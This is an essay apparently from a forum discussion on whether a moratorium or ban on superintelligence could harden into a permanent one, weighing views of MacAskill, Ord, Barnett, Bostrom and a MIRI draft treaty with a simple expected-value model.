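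MacAskill is close to undecided about the present pace, but he said he leaned towards thinking that going somewhat faster now would be mildly good. He argued that faster progress today would spread the intelligence explosion over a longer period and warn society sooner. AI would also begin automating its own research when computing power was scarcer, which would limit how far it could advance through software alone. This view is compatible with wanting to slow the explosion itself, but it requires governments to gain the power to slow down before they need it. Ord's moratorium is less exposed to the risk that they gain it too late, because it would start earlier.

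In *Idea*, a forum post from February, MacAskill (2026) proposes a much shorter pause than Ord's. Once a panel of experts confirmed that AI had crossed a threshold set by technical benchmarks, the United States would halt frontier development for one month and call an international convention on how to govern what came next. By then, advanced AI could help the delegates deliberate. Also in February, MacAskill argued in an interview that a coalition of democracies could build superintelligence more safely than any single actor. He was planning how to build superintelligence, while Ord wants broad public consent before anyone does.

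The EA Forum's entry *Long reflection* credits MacAskill with suggesting a period of perhaps "a million years". In the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018), where he made the remark, he was discussing how long humanity might take to work out what is right. The remark can be read as support for a far longer halt to AI, but he was not proposing a halt. He imagined AI systems supplying arguments in moral philosophy while people kept the final judgement, at least at first.

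Like Ord, MacAskill wanted humanity to bring the risk of extinction close to zero before this reflection began. To have a 50% chance of lasting a million years, humanity would need to keep that risk to no more than about 1 in 14,000 per century.

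## Would a permanent ban destroy potential or postpone it?

Most people campaigning against superintelligence want to postpone it rather than ban it permanently. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 71,000 people have signed, called for a prohibition until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and control it, and the public strongly supported going ahead. Even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, once genetically engineered geniuses have helped the world prepare for it, as Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. However, about 30 per cent of Americans think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

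A ban could still become permanent if the people who imposed it, or their descendants, never agreed to lift it.

### How a conditional ban could harden

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, contains a draft treaty that shows what such a prohibition might involve. A coalition led by the United States and China would outlaw research that brought superintelligence closer and any training run using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, somewhat less than developers used for several well-known models of 2025. Inspectors would monitor every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could still use existing AI, and companies could still develop narrow systems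 such as self-driving cars.

Scher and colleagues expect this halt to last for decades if necessary. They suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years, experts agree that their methods work, and governments can control misuse. But the draft treaty has no expiry date, and changing it requires consensus on an executive council whose founding members are the United States and China. Either country could therefore keep the ban in force by itself, even if everyone else thought the conditions had been met. A country could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and the remaining members could still use force against any superintelligence project it started. These rules would obstruct a government with good reason to end the halt as much as one that wanted to race ahead.

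In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an EA Forum essay, Matthew Barnett (2023) put the chance of an indefinite pause at 10 to 50 per cent. He meant legal restrictions that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date, "without necessarily lasting forever". He discussed a permanent ban separately, and did not find his scenarios for it particularly plausible.

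He gave examples of how a long halt might come about. Governments might outlaw AI from the start, as many have outlawed human cloning. They might also keep extending a temporary measure. Germany's moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 was supposed to last three months but became part of a plan to close every reactor. Or regulators might leave AI legal but make the rules so strict that nobody could build it.

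Barnett thought governments would extend a temporary ban by default. If they demanded proof that an AI system was not hiding its intentions, he doubted developers could provide it within decades, or perhaps even centuries. The Future of Life Institute asks for scientific consensus, which is a weaker requirement than proof, but scientists would still have to agree about a kind of machine that nobody had built.

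### Can a ban last without tyranny?

A commenter on the EA Forum argues that superintelligence will get easier to build as long as science and technology keep advancing. To maintain a moratorium indefinitely, governments would therefore have to either stop progress in general or eventually watch every person and every computer. The commenter thinks either would be an existential catastrophe, but would welcome a moratorium that ended after years or decades.

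This worry rests on two fast trends. Barnett notes that the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if a ban made hardware about ten times as expensive, another decade of progress could cancel the increase. Algorithms improve even faster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third every year, which would be a 59,000-fold reduction over ten years (3¹⁰). Home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous, and Scher and colleagues agree that it would be wrong to monitor them.

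They would restrict research to stop the trend. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview them, keep track of where they work and place auditors in risky organisations. This would be a heavy burden on a small profession, but far less intrusive than the "freedom tag" Bostrom imagined, a collar with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear. Monitoring researchers might work as long as progress depends on rare experts and large data centres. By the same estimates, though, millions of people already have basic technical knowledge of AI, and if a few of them could make a breakthrough on ordinary machines, governments would face the dilemma again.

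The person whose post prompted the dilemma replied that protective technologies, including narrow AI, might improve faster than the means of building superintelligence. The moratorium could then survive while most other research continued. That is plausible for a few decades, but a permanent ban would need the protective technologies to stay ahead forever.

Another forum contributor argues that people in AI overlook how often an industry stalls without great upheaval. American regulators tightened the rules on nuclear power until new plants were uneconomic, though they never outlawed it. Other countries continued to build reactors, mostly to designs from before 1970, and the rest of the economy kept growing. The contributor concedes that this history covers only about 50 years. A ban lasting a thousand years would need each generation to persuade the next that it was worthwhile. A police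 state would need this too, since it could not last if even its own elite stopped believing in it.

But nuclear power was never as tempting as AI. Barnett thinks a country that broke an AI ban might become richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined. He compares the problem to tax havens, which are so lucrative that they persist despite many attempts to close them. He concludes that sustaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he admits this is uncertain.

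One of Barnett's critics replied in the comments that governments would abandon the pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. Barnett answered that such rule is not far-fetched, since about 26 per cent of the world's people already live in closed autocracies. His figure shows that tyranny is common within countries, but a world government would be something new. If the critic is right, governments would give up a ban that they could enforce only through totalitarian rule. Superintelligence would then arrive late, perhaps in dangerous circumstances, but humanity would not have lost its potential by waiting. A ban destroys that potential only if it lasts indefinitely. Someone who argues both that a ban cannot hold and that it would destroy humanity's future can therefore reconcile the two claims only by supposing that a police state would enforce the ban.

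Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty creates some opportunities for authoritarians, but they think the present course creates more. A private company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. This is a strong defense of a temporary halt, which could give governments time to prevent that outcome, but a weaker defense of a permanent ban, because the enforcement powers would never lapse.

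### Could people reach the same technology more slowly?

A contributor to the EA Forum has argued that longtermists should fear a lasting ban on advanced AI almost as much as extinction, even a ban without tyranny. In the contributor's example, humanity gives up advanced AI and lives on Earth for another 100,000 years, about as well as people live now, until a supervolcano or an asteroid kills everyone. Humanity would then have achieved perhaps a billionth of its potential, which is hardly better than dying out this century when compared with a future that achieves half.

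The contributor credits Ord with the definition of existential catastrophe behind this argument, but the wording is very close to Bostrom's. The mistake makes the argument look easier than it is, because Bostrom, unlike Ord, counts permanent stagnation as a catastrophe by definition.

The billionth is an assumption, and the 100,000 years look pessimistic. Ord's upper limit on natural risk, 1 in 10,000 per century, implies that humanity would survive natural dangers for about a million years on average. But surviving ten times as long would only raise the share to a hundred-millionth. Almost all the loss comes from assuming that people without advanced AI would never settle other star systems. If they settled them 10,000 years later than they would have with superintelligence, the loss from the delay would be 0.0002 per cent, based on Ord's figure for receding galaxies.

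The contributor doubts that humans without advanced AI would ever settle space, because doing so might require self-replicating probes, engineering whole planets, and governments that work across interstellar distances. These are good reasons to expect AI to help a great deal, but they don't show that human researchers would fail if they had many thousands of years and good narrow tools.

Recent mathematics is the most striking evidence of how much AI can speed up research. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a 2026 LessWrong post, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. But people were already solving up to four of these problems a year, and nobody can tell which of the 32, if any, they would never have solved without AI. The systems that produced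 these results already exist, so a ban that allowed people to keep using them, as Scher and colleagues intend for existing AI that is safe, would preserve some of the acceleration.

The slow route has its own dangers. MacAskill's argument about shrinking numbers of researchers suggests that progress could fade away before humanity reached the stars. Barnett adds that a very long delay might change what people value. Bostrom's case for patience in "Astronomical Waste" assumes that a civilisation that expands into space in a million years would be as good as one that expands soon. Barnett finds this odd coming from people who fear that AI will have the wrong values, because a million years of cultural and biological evolution could also leave our descendants with values we would reject. By that reasoning, even a ban that eventually ended might lose much of the future's value. But today's values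 might be mistaken, and people who hope for a long reflection want some of them to change.

### Would a good life on Earth be enough?

Some people would not regret it if humanity never settled space. In January 2024 a forum contributor defended a future in which humanity lives much as it did in 2010 for ten thousand years or more. In that future, nobody builds superintelligence or uploads a mind to a computer, and nobody lives longer than about a century. This goes well beyond a ban on superintelligence, which would still let doctors look for a cure for ageing.

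Several commenters answered that such a world might be tolerable, apart from its treatment of animals, but much better ones were possible. One pointed out that the universe could support far more minds if most ran on computers. The contributor replied that digital minds would not be persons, that quality of life matters more than the number of lives, and that larger populations suffer more. No discovery about AI could settle this disagreement, because the two sides could agree on every fact about the future and still rank these worlds differently.

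In a note added on 15 January, the contributor says they no longer think permanently stalling technology is realistic, and that even a long pause may not be feasible. They do not retract the claim that the world of 2010 would be worth keeping.

The contributor who hoped that protective technology could sustain a moratorium offered a more moderate defence. This contributor thinks a world with drastically slower progress could still flourish, and suspects that people who want to explore every possible technology treat progress as an end in itself. Utilitarians can answer that they value technology only for the lives it makes possible, and this answer is much stronger if they count digital lives fully. If counting those lives made a future among the stars a billion times as valuable as one on Earth, someone who saw only a 1 per cent chance that digital lives matter would still find the larger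 future worth ten million times more in expectation. Many philosophers distrust reasoning in which a small chance of something enormous outweighs everything else. Someone who rejects such reasoning and doubts that digital minds matter could reasonably judge that a secure and happy Earth keeps a large share of what is worth having.

### How much risk of permanence is acceptable?

A simple model shows how these disagreements combine. Its numbers are only an illustration. Building superintelligence now carries a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe, and waiting cuts this to 2 per cent, but there is a probability q that the ban hardens and never ends. A future in which superintelligence goes well is worth 1, and a hardened ban keeps a share k of that value. Building now is worth 0.9 and waiting is worth 0.98(1 − q) + kq, so waiting is better if

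q < 0.08 / (0.98 − k)

If a hardened ban keeps none of the value, q must be below about 8 per cent. If it keeps half, the limit rises to about 17 per cent. The table gives the limits for other levels of risk from building now, keeping the risk after waiting at 2 per cent.

| Risk of building now | Highest acceptable q if a hardened ban keeps nothing | Highest acceptable q if it keeps half |
|---|---|---|
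| 3% | 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 8% | 17% |
| 30% | 29% | 58% |
| 50% | 49% | 100% |

Someone with a low estimate of the risk from AI should therefore be very wary of a ban that might become permanent. But someone who puts the risk at 50 per cent and thinks life on Earth is worth half the best future should prefer waiting unless the ban is certain to be permanent, in which case the two choices are equally good. A cruel world government could make k negative and lower all the limits. Other existential risks lower them too. If success with AI now would end all those other risks at once, and they otherwise stayed at the 1 in 15 per century that Ord's 2020 estimates imply, a 50-year wait would reduce the 8 per cent limit to about 5 per cent, and a 100-year wait would reduce it to under 2 per cent.

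Nobody has a good estimate of q, the chance that a halt, once begun, never ends. Barnett's 10 to 50 per cent cannot be used for q, because he was estimating the chance that a long halt would happen at all.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the danger of building AGI against the dangers of waiting. On his model, humanity should go ahead once another year of safety work would reduce the risk of deployment by no more than the risk of some other catastrophe in that year. He was surprised how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few per cent. He reached that result without assuming any chance of a permanent ban, and including that chance would strengthen the case for haste.

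Bostrom's 2026 paper goes much further, but only because he considers people alive today and leaves out future generations. If superintelligence would raise their average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, building it at once would give them longer lives on average as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97 per cent. When Bostrom allows for safety research, the best delay under his formula is still zero for an initial risk of 10 per cent, unless researchers can cut that risk by about a fifth every year. With an initial risk of 50 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about nine years.

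In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He writes that, at 58, he fears AI may kill him before he turns 65. Bostrom's conclusions are less sweeping than his arithmetic suggests. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he left the analysis of existential risk for later work, which he might never do. He added in the LessWrong discussion of the paper that he would not endorse its moral standpoint all things considered. The paper therefore gives longtermists little reason to abandon his 2003 argument for patience.

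Bostrom's warnings about how pauses go wrong do apply to longtermists. One is that a brief moratorium "calcifies into a de facto permaban". He suggests that this could happen without anyone wanting it, because each time the agreed date arrived, the people in charge might prefer to wait a little longer. Even if everyone's preferences stayed consistent over time, the decision might always fall to people young and healthy enough to gain from another delay. Competition would normally end such delays, but an international body with wide discretion would have no competitors. An online critic objected that a realistic global pause would have no fixed length, and that governments would lift it when they agreed either that superintelligence was safe or that the risk was worth taking. There would then be no deadline to miss, but governments could still keep putting off that agreement.

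Bostrom thinks the danger of a halt becoming permanent depends on the kind of halt. A leading company that slows down to work on safety can wait only until its rivals catch up. An international prohibition is the most likely to become permanent, because tight enforcement would leave nowhere for development to continue. He also expects a government moratorium to last longer if it comes from a political movement that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence than if officials adopt it for technical reasons. Ord, who commented on the paper before Bostrom released it, wants a halt that is international and rests partly on a moral norm. These features would help to stop a reckless developer but would also make the halt harder to end.
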